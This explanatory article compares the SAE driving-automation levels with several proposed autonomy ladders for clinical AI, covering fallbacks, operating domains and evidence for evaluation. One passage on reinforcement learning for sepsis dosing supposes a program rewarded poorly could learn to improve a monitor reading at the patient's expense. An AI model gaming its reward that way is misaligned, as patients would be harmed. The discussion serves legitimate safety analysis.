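# Autonomy levels for clinical AI modelled on the levels of driving automation

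## What are the driving levels, and why did medicine borrow them?

Clinical AI is software used in medical decisions. Some systems flag a suspicious shadow on a scan for a radiologist to look at, some estimate a patient's risk or propose a dose, and a few issue results that no clinician checks first. Since 2020, several groups have proposed autonomy ladders, which sort these systems into five or six numbered levels by how much they do without a human. The ladders are commonly modelled on the scale engineers use for self-driving cars, which is the source of much of what is useful in them and some of what is awkward.

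### How J3016 sorts driving systems

The driving levels come from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard known as J3016. SAE International, an association of engineers and technical experts in the aerospace, car and commercial-vehicle industries, first issued it in January 2014. The standard adopts most of an earlier scale from Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute and adds a level for full automation at the top.

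J3016 covers only the real-time work of driving: steering, changing speed, noticing what is on the road and responding to it, planning manoeuvres, and signalling. It does not cover deciding where to go or when to leave. The level depends on who or what steers and brakes, who or what watches the road and responds to events there, who or what serves as the fallback, and how wide a range of conditions the system is designed for. The fallback is the person or system that must deal with the situation when the driving system fails or leaves those conditions. J3016 calls the conditions the "operational design domain", or operating domain for short. They can include road type, weather, time of day, speed and geography.

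| Level | Who steers and brakes | Who watches the road and responds | Who is the fallback | Operating domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1, driver assistance | Driver and system | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2, partial automation | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3, conditional automation | System | System | A human who is ready to take over | Limited |
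| 4, high automation | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5, full automation | System | System | System | Unlimited |

At level 0 the driver does all the driving, though the car may have some automatic features. Blind-spot warnings don't change the driver's job. Automatic emergency braking and electronic stability control act on the car only for a moment, so they don't raise its level, because J3016 grades sustained automation. Conventional cruise control is also level 0 because it does not respond to anything outside the car. Much of clinical AI consists of alerts, which on a literal reading of J3016 would always be level 0.

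Level 1 systems handle either steering or speed. The usual example is adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set gap to the car ahead. Level 2 systems handle both at once. At both levels, the system recognises only some of what happens on the road, and the driver has to deal with the rest. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide to the standard, gives a simple test for anyone in the driver's seat: "If you're expected to pay attention, you're still driving".

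The human's role changes between level 2 and level 3. At level 2 the car may do all the steering and braking on a motorway, but the driver must keep watching and correct it unprompted. At level 3 the system does the watching too, and the human may stop supervising but must still respond to a "request to intervene". The system issues this request when it detects a fault in itself or is about to leave its operating domain, and the person in the driver's seat must then either resume driving or bring the car to a safe stop. SAE International gives the example of a traffic-jam system that reaches a crash scene it cannot handle and alerts the user, who takes over and steers around the wreck. A level 3 system must be able to keep driving for at least several seconds after such an alert, to give the human time to take over.

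J3016 calls the human's state at level 3 "receptivity" and distinguishes it from monitoring, since a person can notice a fire alarm without having been watching it. The level 3 user must notice a request to take over, and must also notice an obvious failure such as a burst tyre even if no request comes, but isn't expected to notice that the glass has fallen out of a wing mirror. The levels describe the role the design gives the human, not what the human actually does, so a user who has fallen asleep at level 3 is still the fallback by definition. Some cars will then stop in their lane as a last resort, but J3016 leaves that function outside the levels.

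A level 4 system is its own fallback, so it must be able to reach what the standard calls a "minimal risk condition", a stable, stopped state, without human help. A driverless taxi that develops a fault in a city centre might switch on its hazard lights, pull over, park and summon assistance. On a motorway, the person in the driver's seat is a passenger and may sleep. The car can alert that passenger that the motorway is about to end, but the alert is not a request to intervene, because the car will stop safely if nobody reacts. If a system can pull over by itself in most situations but needs the human in the rest, SAE International classifies it as level 3.

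The user's power to take back control changes at the same point. Up to level 3, the system must disengage as soon as the user asks, but from level 4 it may delay. For instance, it may first move the car out of a high-speed convoy with gaps too small for a human to manage safely.

These rules depend on a car in trouble usually being able to stop. A clinical system that reaches its limits halfway through treating a septic patient cannot safely do the same. Anyone who borrows level 4 for medicine has to find a substitute for the safe stop or admit that a clinician is still the fallback.

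Level 5 differs from level 4 only in its operating domain. A level 5 system can drive wherever, and in whatever weather, a typically skilled human could, though it is allowed to pull over and wait out a white-out snowstorm. The public now encounters the scale through level 4 vehicles. Božović (2026), in *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation...*, uses Waymo's driverless taxis as the example of level 4 and asks what still separates them from level 5.

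A narrow operating domain can make a high level easy to reach. Airport shuttles on closed tracks have run at level 4 for decades, while a level 3 system for open roads, mixed traffic and bad weather is much harder to build. SAE International acknowledges that the system's role and its operating conditions are separate axes, which J3016 combines into one "for simplicity". An accurate description of a system at levels 1 to 4 therefore needs both its level and its domain. In medicine, the operating domain is the patients, settings and tasks for which developers designed and tested a system. A program that works alone on one kind of image from one kind of patient may be a smaller achievement than one that helps a physician with every patient.

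### How to read a level

Levels apply to individual features rather than whole cars. One car may offer adaptive cruise control at level 1, motorway assistance at level 2, a traffic-jam feature at level 3 and valet parking at level 4. The car's level at any moment is that of the feature in use. The hospital equivalent would be a software package with several functions, each with its own level.

SAE International also attaches a set of reading instructions to the numbers, and these are less well known than the numbers themselves.

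- The manufacturer assigns the level, and the level expresses what the manufacturer designed the feature to do. No test or set of tests can conclusively verify it. A level 4 prototype with a safety driver on board is still level 4, and a level 5 system that fails on one particular road does not drop to level 4 for that reason alone.
- The levels are names for different divisions of labour. They imply no ranking by merit, sophistication or order of arrival, so level 4 is not "better" than level 2.
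- Each feature has exactly one level, and there are no fractions. A "level 2.5" would blur the split of roles that the levels exist to make clear.
- The scale is descriptive and technical. It imposes no requirements and allocates no legal responsibility, and nobody should infer from a level that a feature is safe or unsafe.

The drafters also avoid the word "autonomous", though medical authors kept it when they adopted the levels. The drafters object that people apply it to anything from level 1 to level 5, and that even the most advanced driving system isn't really self-governing, because it follows algorithms and obeys its users' commands.

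The April 2021 edition of J3016 remains current, though a revision is under way. SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021) describes the edition's main change as clearer language on the difference between levels 3 and 4, along with new terms for remote support. The British standards catalogue still listed the international counterpart, ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), as current but under review in September 2026. DIN, the German standards institute, records a revision project under the same title that began on 8 August 2023. The first general set of medical levels, in 2020, drew on SAE International's previous edition, from June 2018, which already had the six levels and the rule that they apply to features.

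### What a clinical decision consists of

Applying the driving levels to medicine first requires a clinical counterpart to steering, braking and watching the road. A clinical decision divides fairly naturally into four functions: data gathering, interpretation, recommendation and sign-off. For a patient with a cough and a fever, a person or a machine gathers the history, the temperature and a chest X-ray. The shadow on the X-ray is then interpreted as a probable pneumonia, and the recommendation might be a particular antibiotic at a particular dose. Sign-off makes the recommendation final, so that care proceeds on it. In this case, it is the physician's signature on the prescription.

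The division resembles one that human-factors researchers made long before clinical AI became a commercial product. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) wanted an objective basis for deciding which functions of a system to automate, and how far. An influential earlier system, by Sheridan and Verplank, had ranked automation on a single ten-level scale. The 2000 model separated four stages that correspond to stages of human information processing: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and implementing the action. Designers can then automate each stage to a different degree.

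Data gathering and interpretation match the first two of these stages. The clinical list splits the third, the selection of a decision, into recommending an option and signing off on it, because who makes the final decision matters so much in medicine. Implementation, such as giving the drug or cutting the tissue, comes after sign-off, and most clinical AI plays no part in it. Parasuraman and colleagues also warned that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". A physician who signs off on a machine's recommendation is doing a different job from one who works out the answer alone.

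Driving automation and clinical AI have mostly automated the four functions in different orders. In J3016, automation starts with action. At levels 1 and 2 the system moves the car while the human does most of the monitoring, which the system takes over only at level 3. Clinical AI has mostly started with monitoring, so software reads the scan while humans make the decision and carry out the treatment. A medical level 2 therefore cannot directly copy a driving level 2. Anyone designing medical levels has had to choose which function to automate first, and different designers may choose differently.

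### Why two categories were not enough

Before the ladders, writers on clinical AI mostly used two categories: assistive AI, which informs a clinician's decision, and autonomous AI, which decides without a clinician. The split is useful for questions that need a binary answer, such as who is liable for an error or how an insurer should pay for the service. Bitterman, Aerts and Mak, who proposed the 2020 ladder, agreed, but argued that the split hides a spectrum of differences that matter in the clinic.

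The assistive category includes both a program that circles a spot on a mammogram and one that delivers a finished diagnosis which a busy clinician approves in two seconds, although the second has far more influence on the patient's care. The autonomous category is just as mixed, because it can include both a system that passes doubtful cases to a doctor and one that has no doctor as backup. The driving levels already had terms for these differences, in particular the fallback and the limited operating domain.

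Robotics had already borrowed the driving levels. Yang, Cambias and colleagues (2017), in *Medical robotics*, set out six levels of autonomy for medical robots in the journal *Science Robotics*. The borrowing was open enough that Western University's press release about the paper, *Rules needed to guide rapidly evolving field of medical robotics* (2017), began with the rules for autonomous vehicles. Nagy and Haidegger (2022), in *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation*, also trace the surgical scale to the driving levels. They list its levels as no autonomy, robot assistance, task-level autonomy, supervised autonomy, high-level autonomy and full autonomy. At level 2, the surgeon must recognise and solve any problem. From level 3, the robot must recognise the problem and either solve it or send the surgeon a handover request.

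That is close to the step from level 2 to level 3 in a car, but Nagy and Haidegger call their level 3 "supervised", whereas level 3 in J3016 is where the human no longer has to supervise. A reader who knows the car version could easily misunderstand what the surgeon is supposed to do.

The driving levels probably also appealed because they were familiar. The cardiologist Eric Topol had used them in a 2019 forecast for medicine, and a reader who has heard of a level 4 taxi needs little introduction to a level 4 diagnostic system. SAE International says J3016 is meant, among other things, to clarify the human's role, help lawmakers settle questions of scope and provide a useful shorthand, all of which clinical AI lacked. Bitterman, Aerts and Mak also hoped that graded levels would improve how systems are sorted by risk and the standards for evaluating them. J3016 was never meant for those uses,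 since its levels state design intent and imply nothing about safety. A medical scale that ties liability or testing to its levels therefore needs its own evidence for that link.

Four ladders make up the main comparison:

- **2020:** the Bitterman ladder, with five levels for medical AI in general, by Bitterman, Aerts and Mak in *The Lancet Digital Health*.
- **2021:** the Festor ladder, with five levels, 0 to 4, for clinical decision systems, by Festor and colleagues.
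- **2025:** the Kim ladder, with six levels, 0 to 5, for healthcare AI agents, by Kim and colleagues.
- **2026:** the Shujaat ladder, with six levels, 0 to 5, for dentistry, by Shujaat.

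## What did the 2020 Lancet Digital Health proposal say?

The Bitterman ladder comes from "Approaching autonomy in medical artificial intelligence", a three-page Comment by Danielle Bitterman, Hugo Aerts and Raymond Mak in *The Lancet Digital Health* of September 2020. It proposes a classification and does not report an experiment. Bitterman and her colleagues complained that people broadly agreed a medical algorithm's autonomy matters for its risk, but nobody had defined or classified that autonomy well. In a short summary on a Harvard Medical School website, *Defining autonomy in medical AI*, they call the ladder "a risk-based model for levels of autonomy in medical AI" and say it is meant to inform regulation and clinical evaluation.

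The summary refers to how autonomously developers intend a system to work, so the levels start from design intent, as they do in the driving standard, J3016. The word "risk-based" departs from that standard.

### Three determinants of risk

Bitterman, Aerts and Mak say the risk of a system's autonomy depends on three factors. The first is who monitors medical events, such as a fall in blood pressure or a new shadow on a scan, and who responds to them. A program that detects a fall in blood pressure and alerts a nurse gives the nurse a chance to catch a mistake before it affects the patient, unlike a program that changes the drug infusion itself.

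The second determinant is who the developers expect to step in as the backup decision-maker, and whether that person is available. This is the medical version of the fallback in J3016. It matters most for systems that act on their own. Rokach (2026), in *The Clinical Trial Pipeline Reveals the Next Wave of Artificial Intelligence*, singles out a trial of one such system from 8,532 registered studies of clinical AI. The software controls the dose of an anaesthetic, ciprofol, during surgical abortion. It adjusts the infusion according to the patient's vital signs and depth of sedation, with no anaesthetist involved in the individual dosing decisions. This description establishes the first determinant but not the second. Even with identical software, having an anaesthetist in the room, ready to take over the syringe pump, is a different arrangement from having none in the building.

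A developer may also design a system on the assumption that a specialist will take the difficult cases, but a small hospital may then run it at night with no specialist on duty. If a medical level also depends on who is available, the same product could have different levels in different hospitals. J3016 avoids this problem by grading only the role that the design gives the human.

The third determinant is how specific the medical domain, the health system and the population are. In J3016's terms, these make up most of the operating domain. The health system matters because hospitals differ in their equipment, record-keeping and habits of care, and software can depend on all of these without anyone having planned it. Tools that search patient records for early signs of sepsis are an example. The National Academy of Medicine's *Meeting the Moment*, a paper on the adoption of diagnostic AI,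 reports significant concerns about whether these tools are useful and whether they carry over from one geographic setting to another.

None of the three determinants covers how badly a wrong output would hurt the patient. A system that books follow-up scans and one that doses a sedative could match on all three and still differ greatly in the harm they could cause. This is a substantial omission in a model presented as risk-based. It may be better to read the levels as a measure of one contributor to risk, the lack of a human check, and to account for the severity of a possible error separately.

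### The five levels

The levels run from 1 to 5: data presentation, clinical decision support, conditional automation, high automation and full automation. Levels 3 to 5 use the names and numbers from J3016. Levels 1 and 2 have different names because J3016's terms, "driver assistance" and "partial automation", describe shared steering and braking, which have no close equivalent in most clinical software.

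Applying the three determinants to these names, with the driving scale as a guide to the upper levels, gives roughly this division of labour:

| Level | Who monitors and who responds | Backup decision-maker | Domain, system and population | Older category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, data presentation | AI processes and displays data; clinician responds | None needed, as the clinician already decides | Specific | Assistive |
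| 2, clinical decision support | AI analyses data and offers advice; clinician decides on the response | Clinician | Specific | Assistive |
| 3, conditional automation | AI does both | Clinician, on standby | Specific | Autonomous |
| 4, high automation | AI does both | No clinician on standby | Specific | Autonomous |
| 5, full automation | AI does both | No clinician on standby | Unrestricted | Autonomous |

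For a patient with a cough and a fever, level 1 software marks a shadow on the chest X-ray, and the physician works out what it is and what to do. At level 2, the software also labels the shadow as probable pneumonia or suggests an antibiotic, and the physician accepts or rejects the advice. The physician is now checking a judgement instead of forming one, though the patient may notice no difference.

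At level 3, the software makes the diagnosis and decides on the treatment itself, but a physician remains available for cases it cannot handle. At level 4, there is no backup physician, though the software still works only on the kinds of patient and hospital its developers designed it for. A level 5 system would have to handle any patient in any health system.

The largest change comes between levels 2 and 3, as it does in J3016. In the medical scale, however, the machine already monitors from level 1, and at level 3 it takes on the response as well. A medical level 2 system only gives advice, though someone who knows the driving scale well may expect it to act on the patient under supervision.

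Levels 1 and 2 are assistive, but level 3 is harder to classify. If "autonomous" means that the AI decides without a clinician, level 3 is autonomous, because ordinarily no clinician takes part. Read literally, the National Academy of Medicine's definition could make it assistive. The Academy describes assistive tools as those that involve a human "to some degree" in analysis and decision-making, and a physician on standby could meet that description. The classification depends on whether a backup who may never be called counts as involved. A separate level for conditional automation can at least isolate that question, which a two-way split cannot settle.

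The Comment also discusses alerts, preparing clinicians for system failure, liability and testing in stages, all of which its authors connect to the level.

### Why the authors thought level 5 unlikely in the near term

Bitterman, Aerts and Mak did not expect fully automated medical AI soon, because every new medical domain and population needs its own clinical evaluation. Showing that a system works for adults in Boston does not show that it works for children there, or for adults in Lagos. Level 5 requires evidence for every use, rather than the one bounded use required for Level 4, and the number of uses keeps growing as treatments, equipment and diseases change.

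This argument is about evidence, so a more capable model doesn't refute it. A language model that can discuss any specialty removes one obstacle to level 5, which was that each program could do only one task. But somebody must still find out how the model performs on each group of patients.

Trial registrations suggest how uneven that evidence is. Rokach found that Africa, South Asia and South America together account for under 5% of registered clinical AI trials. Ear, nose and throat medicine and oncology make up nearly two-fifths, while medical genetics makes up 0.4%. The trials are also small, with a median of 193 participants, and 35% enrol fewer than 100. These figures don't measure how well any system works. But if each domain and population does need its own evaluation, most of those evaluations have barely begun.

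One reasonable objection is that nobody re-tests physicians on every population before they treat a new kind of patient. Medicine relies on general training, a licence and some trust that skill transfers, and J3016 defines its own level 5 by what a typically skilled human driver can manage. If studies in a varied sample of hospitals showed that a system's performance hardly changed from one to the next, regulators might reasonably stop asking for a fresh trial every time, which would shorten the route to level 5. This seems right, but someone would first have to show that performance is stable, and transfer is hardest to judge in the places with the fewest trials.

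Verdicchio and Perin (2022), in *When Doctors and AI Interact*, go further and argue that full automation in medicine is undesirable, however good the evidence becomes. They consider four arguments and treat two as inconclusive. The first is that AI learns from imperfect human data, but some systems may already be at least as accurate as professionals. The second is that medicine needs human intuition and creativity, but machines can also produce surprising solutions. Verdicchio and Perin put more weight on the other two arguments, which concern security and opacity. An attacker can reverse the software's classification of a medical image by altering a few pixels, a change invisible to the human eye. Patients also have a right to an explanation of decisions about their care, and a doctor cannot explain a diagnosis from a system whose reasoning nobody can follow.

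The security argument is strongest where a clinician also reads the image, because an alteration too small for people to see should not mislead a person. A clinician who only waits for the system to call gives much less protection, because nothing prompts the system to call when an altered image has misled it. The opacity argument also applies below level 5. Verdicchio and Perin conclude that a doctor must take an active and responsible part in every decision-making process. That also rules out levels 3 and 4 on the Bitterman ladder, since level 4 has no doctor and level 3 involves one only in some cases. Their "full automation" is therefore closer to "any automation of the decision", and anyone who accepts their conclusion would stop at level 2. Bitterman, Aerts and Mak make a forecast only about level 5, so they could still consider levels 3 and 4 acceptable in the right setting.

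### Gaps in the scheme

The ladder has no level 0. Starting at 1 lets a five-level scheme keep the driving numbers for its top three levels, but it leaves no place for ordinary care without AI, the natural baseline for any comparison. Later scales restored the level. The scale for clinical AI agents in *BehaviorSFT* (2025) begins with a level at which the software gives no help with any clinical task. The Shujaat ladder, in *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry*, does the same and gives examples: a dentist reading radiographs unaided, conventional impressions of the teeth, and staff keeping the appointment book.

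Developers often test a system silently, running it on live patient data while hiding its output from staff. Rokach counted 1,802 silent trials and another 3,259 that only test software on past data. Together these make up nearly three-fifths of the total, and the AI doesn't affect anyone's care in any of them. Rokach's four-level scale gives silent systems their own level, the lowest. The Bitterman ladder has no such level, but it may not need one if levels express intended use, because a silent trial doesn't change how the system is meant to be used. Readers would then have to know the intended use, which trial reports don't always make clear.

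The larger gap is that the Comment has no step-by-step method for assigning a level and no set of real products graded in full. It is unclear who should do the grading, which documents they should use, or what they should do when the determinants suggest different levels. Suppose a system acts alone and has a specialist on standby, but the specialist covers four hospitals and usually answers within an hour. Whether that is conditional or high automation depends on how quickly the specialist must respond, and the three determinants include no time limit.

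A procedure would help, though Rokach's analysis suggests it would not remove every dispute. Rokach wrote explicit coding rules for four levels and used a language model, Claude, to apply them to trial descriptions. Level 2 requires evidence that a clinician receives the AI's output and keeps authority over what follows. Level 4 requires the AI to change something like an infusion rate or a ventilator setting without a human approving each adjustment. By these rules, 184 trials reached level 4, about 130 of them trials of automated insulin delivery. The same dataset also had a label for how far each system had progressed towards routine use. Its top category had the same definition as level 4, but only 6 trials received it. Rokach attributes the discrepancy to inconsistent free-text labelling and considers 184 the more reliable figure.

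Level 2 is supposed to leave the clinician in charge, but one of its two subtypes covers AI output that triggers a clinical action without mandatory human review. On the Bitterman ladder, that subtype would count as autonomous AI and the other as assistive.

### Reception

Later authors have taken different things from the Comment, and several have dropped its levels. The National Academy of Medicine cites it for the distinction between assistive and autonomous tools and discusses only the assistive kind, although the Comment criticised this two-way split for how much it conceals. The tools that the Academy groups as assistive include one that builds a three-dimensional picture of a patient's heart vessels from CT scans, and another that combines two questionnaires with videos of a child's behaviour to give a yes-or-no prediction of autism. The first gives a cardiologist a picture and the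 second gives a paediatrician an answer, which is the kind of difference that the distinction between levels 1 and 2 exists to mark.

Denecke and Baudoin (2022), in *A Review of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics in Transformed Health Ecosystems*, use the levels and extend them to robots. They base their diagram of autonomy on the Comment's model and treat autonomy as one dimension among several, alongside the type of system, where it works, what it is for and how invasive it is. Their examples include a semi-autonomous ultrasound scanner, machines that carry things around a building and a digital receptionist that checks patients in. The levels fit the scanner naturally but are a strained fit for the receptionist, because there is hardly a medical event to monitor at the front desk, and even a high level of autonomy there would carry little of the risk the levels were meant to address.

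Verdicchio and Perin make the most direct criticism. They doubt that "autonomy" is a workable concept for medical AI at all. They point out that every such system depends on people, and compare two ways of building one. In the first, doctors help choose the measurements that separate healthy from diseased organs, and programmers write these into the software. In the second, a neural network is adjusted until its answers match those that doctors gave earlier for the same images. Both methods rely on human judgement, though it is less explicit in the second.

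This is true, but it is more an objection to the word "autonomy" than to the levels. The levels depend on who watches, who responds and who stands by at the time of care, and a system built on human judgement can still run with no human present. J3016's drafters had a similar objection to "autonomous" but kept their levels. The dependence on people matters more for deciding who is responsible when something goes wrong, which is Verdicchio and Perin's main subject.

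The proposed levels had still not become a standard by 2026, when *Exploring AI-Augmented Sensemaking of Patient-Generated Health Data* cited the Comment for the point that medicine, unlike aviation, has no standardised levels of AI autonomy. The study gave 16 health professionals a prototype that used a language model to summarise synthetic data from wearable devices, such as step counts and sleep, for patients at risk of heart disease. How much autonomy they would accept depended on their own role. Because prescribing exercise is the core skill of sports scientists, two participants wanted them to use the tool mainly for other work. Others thought that general practitioners and cardiologists could use it for prescriptions, with discretion. The study recommends levels of autonomy that can be set differently for generalists and specialists.

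That finding complicates the second determinant, the availability of a backup. J3016 can assume that the person in the driver's seat knows how to drive, but a clinician may be present, willing and fully qualified and still lack the skill needed to take over from the software. A clinician should therefore count as an available backup only if they are competent in the task at hand.

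## How do the later ladders define their levels?

The Bitterman ladder had no level for care without AI, and Bitterman and colleagues graded no real products in full. A year later, *Levels of Autonomy and Safety Assurance for AI-based Clinical Decision Systems* (Festor, Habli and colleagues, 2021) added one, level 0, and placed a few working systems on its own ladder. The team, from Imperial College London and the University of York, wrote the paper for a workshop on computer safety. Autonomy scales had begun to appear in healthcare, and safety engineers needed to know what to require of systems graded on them.

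The Kim ladder of 2025 covers language models that work as clinical agents, and the Shujaat ladder of 2026 covers dentistry. All three ladders start at 0 and are based in some way on the levels of driving automation, but the same number often means something different on each.

### The Festor ladder

Festor and colleagues distinguish their levels by how the human and the AI arrive at a decision and by who bears responsibility for it. They use self-driving cars as an illustration because cars are easy to picture, and they pair each driving example with an AI that gives drugs. They do not cite J3016.

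| Level | Who decides | Driving example | Drug-dosing example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Human, with no AI | Driver without assistance | Standard care |
| 1 | Human, after a suggestion from the AI | Satellite navigation suggests a direction | Clinicians can see a recommended dose |
| 2 | AI, under permanent human oversight | Car follows its lane on the motorway while the driver keeps hands on the wheel | AI changes the doses while doctors continually check |
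| 3 | AI, with a human available as backup | Car asks the person behind the wheel for help when it cannot deal with a situation | AI changes the doses and can alert staff when it is very uncertain |
| 4 | AI, with no human backup | Car with no driving controls | AI changes the doses with no human backup |

Festor and colleagues would measure any system's performance against level 0, ordinary care without AI, because people add AI to improve on that care. They suggest the same comparison for safety.

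At level 1, clinicians may ignore the AI's advice or never look at it. The team must be able to manage without the software, as a driver can navigate with road signs and a map. Festor and colleagues therefore consider the requirements on a level 1 system "quite low", since a malfunction should have little effect on the decision. This is only true while clinicians keep judging for themselves, and a team that has followed a dosing program for two years may no longer be able to manage without it.

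A level 2 system acts on the patient while an expert watches continuously and can take over at any time. In the drug example, the AI changes the doses itself, but Festor and colleagues also allow a version in which a person gives each dose the AI recommends. This makes levels 1 and 2 harder to distinguish, because a person may give the drug at either level. The difference seems to be that a level 2 recommendation takes effect unless somebody objects. The system is at level 1 if a doctor reads its advice and then writes an order, and at level 2 if a nurse routinely gives each recommended dose while a doctor monitors the recommendations.

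Festor and colleagues describe level 3 as what most people would call true autonomy. Nobody watches the AI all the time, so it must detect when its output may be wrong and alert a human. The human will also take longer to react than at level 2, and that delay must be short enough for the treatment. A few minutes may not matter for a slow ventilator adjustment but could matter a great deal when blood pressure is falling.

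At level 4, the system must handle every situation within its defined scope of use. In 2021 the authors thought this unrealistic for both cars and drug dosing, and doubted that it would ever be desirable in healthcare. Driverless taxis have since made their judgement about cars outdated. Whether it would be desirable in healthcare does not depend on the state of the technology and is still an open question.

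From level 2 upwards, the human's role in the Festor ladder closely matches J3016. Level 1 does not match, because J3016 excludes route planning from driving, so satellite navigation would not count as driving automation above level 0. The Festor ladder also has no level 5, which J3016 reserves for systems with an unlimited operating domain. Even the highest Festor level has a defined scope.

The Festor ladder also differs from the Bitterman ladder. Software that recommends a dose is at level 2 on the Bitterman ladder but at level 1 on the Festor ladder. Festor's level 2 is for software that changes the dose under supervision, which has no level of its own on the Bitterman ladder. If a hospital asked two suppliers for "level 2" systems, one could supply software that displays advice and the other a machine connected to an infusion pump.

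Festor and colleagues also insist that nobody can assess a system's level without knowing its environment and task. They accept that risk tends to rise with autonomy, but point out that a robot that mows a lawn badly does far less harm than a car that leaves its lane on a motorway. A system's level therefore does not show how severe its errors would be. This position is more careful than that of Bitterman and colleagues, who called the levels themselves risk-based.

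### Stroke alerts, sedation and ventilators

The level 1 example is software that detects strokes in CT scans of the brain and automatically alerts physicians. The US Food and Drug Administration had approved such systems by 2021. Festor and colleagues put them at level 1 because they only support clinicians' decisions and help coordinate care. The placement seems right for the software's role in decisions, but it fits awkwardly with the description of level 1 as advice that a clinician can choose not to look at, because an alert is meant to make somebody look. A missed stroke could also do more harm than "minimal impact" suggests if the hospital relies on the software to decide which scans a specialist reads first.

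Closed-loop sedation is at level 2. These systems, prototypes at the time, measure the depth of sedation from the brain's electrical activity and adjust the flow of anaesthetic to match. Similar ones control blood pressure during surgery. The clinician specifies how much of the drug should be present in a part of the body, such as the brain, and the system adjusts the infusion to reach that amount. Festor and colleagues compare this with a clinician who orders an amount of a drug and a second person who works the pump. An anaesthetist supervises throughout and may take over at any point.

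Their example of level 3 is automated ventilator weaning. Weaning is the gradual withdrawal of a breathing machine as a patient recovers, and some ventilators speed it up by adapting to the patient automatically. The authors cite SmartCare/PS, a commercial product that its manufacturer, Dräger, calls an automated weaning protocol. It was already on sale and had the highest level of the three examples, while the sedation systems one level below were still prototypes. As in J3016, a higher level does not imply a more advanced system.

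Closed-loop sedation would meet most of the definition of level 3 if the anaesthetist left the room but stayed on call. It would still need a reliable way to detect situations it cannot handle, which a system designed for constant supervision may not have.

### Reinforcement learning and the "AI Clinician"

Festor and colleagues mainly considered medical AI that used supervised learning. In supervised learning, developers give a program many examples labelled with the right answers, such as brain scans marked "stroke" or "no stroke", and adjust it until its answers match the labels. They can then test it on new scans and count its mistakes.

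In reinforcement learning, the program learns a policy, which is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. The developers adjust the policy to maximize the expected total of future rewards, and the designers choose what earns a reward. This method suits treatments that involve a long series of decisions, each of which changes the patient's condition before the next.

Several of the authors had built such a program, the AI Clinician, for sepsis, a severe infection in which organs begin to fail. It recommends doses of intravenous fluids and of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. It learned from doctors' decisions but was meant to find a better strategy than theirs. Festor and colleagues argue that this makes it much harder to prove safe than a stroke detector, and give three main reasons.

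There is no agreed best treatment for sepsis to use as a comparison. Doctors pursue several aims at once, and these can conflict. A large volume of fluid may temporarily improve the heart's output while reducing blood flow through the organs and raising the risk of kidney failure later. Copying desirable human behaviour, as in supervised learning, is generally more straightforward, but here nobody can say with confidence which behaviour to copy.

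Second, the program cannot learn by trial and error on patients, because it would harm some of them. A program learning to play an Atari game can lose thousands of times without harming anyone, but no simulator reproduces a septic patient well enough to replace practice on real ones. The game screen also shows everything needed for a good decision, whereas data from a real patient are incomplete, so the program may choose a dose based on a wrong estimate of the patient's condition.

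The third reason is that the effects of a dose appear at different times. Blood pressure may respond at once, the kidneys may respond after hours or days, and the final outcome may not be known for weeks. Other treatments and the severity of the illness affect the same outcomes, so it is hard to tell which decision caused which result. Designers must still decide whether to reward the program for an early improvement, an intermediate one or the patient's eventual survival, and a poor choice could teach it to improve a monitor reading at the patient's expense.

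A dosing program adds little when it agrees with the doctors, but when it disagrees, nobody can tell from the old records what would have happened to the same patient on the other dose. With a stroke detector, a disagreement with the label usually counts as an error, and somebody can check by looking at the scan again.

Some of the argument, though, is about sepsis rather than the learning method. A supervised program that copied doctors' treatment of sepsis would have no better standard to copy. One of the closed-loop prototypes that Festor and colleagues cite uses reinforcement learning to control propofol, a common anaesthetic. The first and third problems should be much smaller there, because the target is measurable and the drug acts quickly. The difficulty therefore depends on the speed of feedback and the existence of an agreed goal, as well as on the learning method.

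Festor and colleagues say that reinforcement-learning systems should count as autonomous because they have the potential to intervene on patients. Yet an AI Clinician that only displays a dose for a doctor to consider meets their definition of level 1, the same level as the stroke software. A doctor can check a stroke alert against the scan, but has no comparable way to check whether a recommended dose of vasopressor is the best one. The "quite low" requirements for level 1 therefore make sense for the stroke software but look too lenient for the AI Clinician. Festor and colleagues were working on a safety case for the AI Clinician, which is a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough to use. They intended its contents to vary with both the level of autonomy and the readiness of the hospital.

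### The Kim ladder

By 2025, people also wanted to classify language models that could read a whole patient record and comment on any part of it. The Kim ladder comes from *BehaviorSFT*, a paper about training such models. A team based mainly at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wrote the paper and openly adapted the ladder from J3016. They used the ladder as background to their experiments and did not test it.

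The main distinction is between reactive agents, which answer exactly what a clinician asks, and proactive agents, which volunteer information, raise concerns or suggest actions without being asked. Suppose a patient's chart lists a prescription for a drug and, elsewhere, an allergy to the same drug. If a clinician asks for the latest blood pressure, a reactive agent reports only the blood pressure, while a proactive agent also points out the allergy.

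| Level | What the AI does | What the clinician does |
|---|---|---|
| 0, no automation | Nothing | Performs every task and makes every decision |
| 1, clinician assistance | Displays information and gives simple rule-based alerts, such as a warning about interacting drugs | Interprets the information, decides and acts |
| 2, partial automation (reactive support) | Carries out defined sub-tasks on request or at a preset trigger, such as summarising recent laboratory results | Monitors each sub-task, steps in if the output is wrong and remains responsible for the whole task |
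| 3, conditional automation (contextual proactivity) | Performs some tasks unprompted and makes some decisions in a limited domain, such as suggesting diagnoses, flagging gaps in a care plan or recommending tests | Monitors the AI and the clinical situation, ready to take over |
| 4, high automation (proactive decision support) | Makes significant decisions without oversight for extended periods, such as adjusting doses within set limits, starting standard protocols or triaging patients by urgency | Acts mainly as the fallback for complex, new or out-of-domain cases, and may oversee several patients at once |
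| 5, full automation | Performs all the clinical tasks a human professional can, in all conditions within its defined scope, and adapts to new situations | May not be needed within that scope; oversees the system or handles what lies beyond it |

The operating domain first appears at level 3, where the clinician must take over if the case moves outside the domain, the AI cannot handle something, or its suggestions are inappropriate. At level 4, the AI handles most situations inside the domain and the clinician handles the rest. J3016 also limits the domain at levels 1 and 2, and there is a good case for doing the same in medicine. A program that summarises laboratory results for adults may leave out what matters in a newborn, even if a clinician asked for the summary and reads it carefully.

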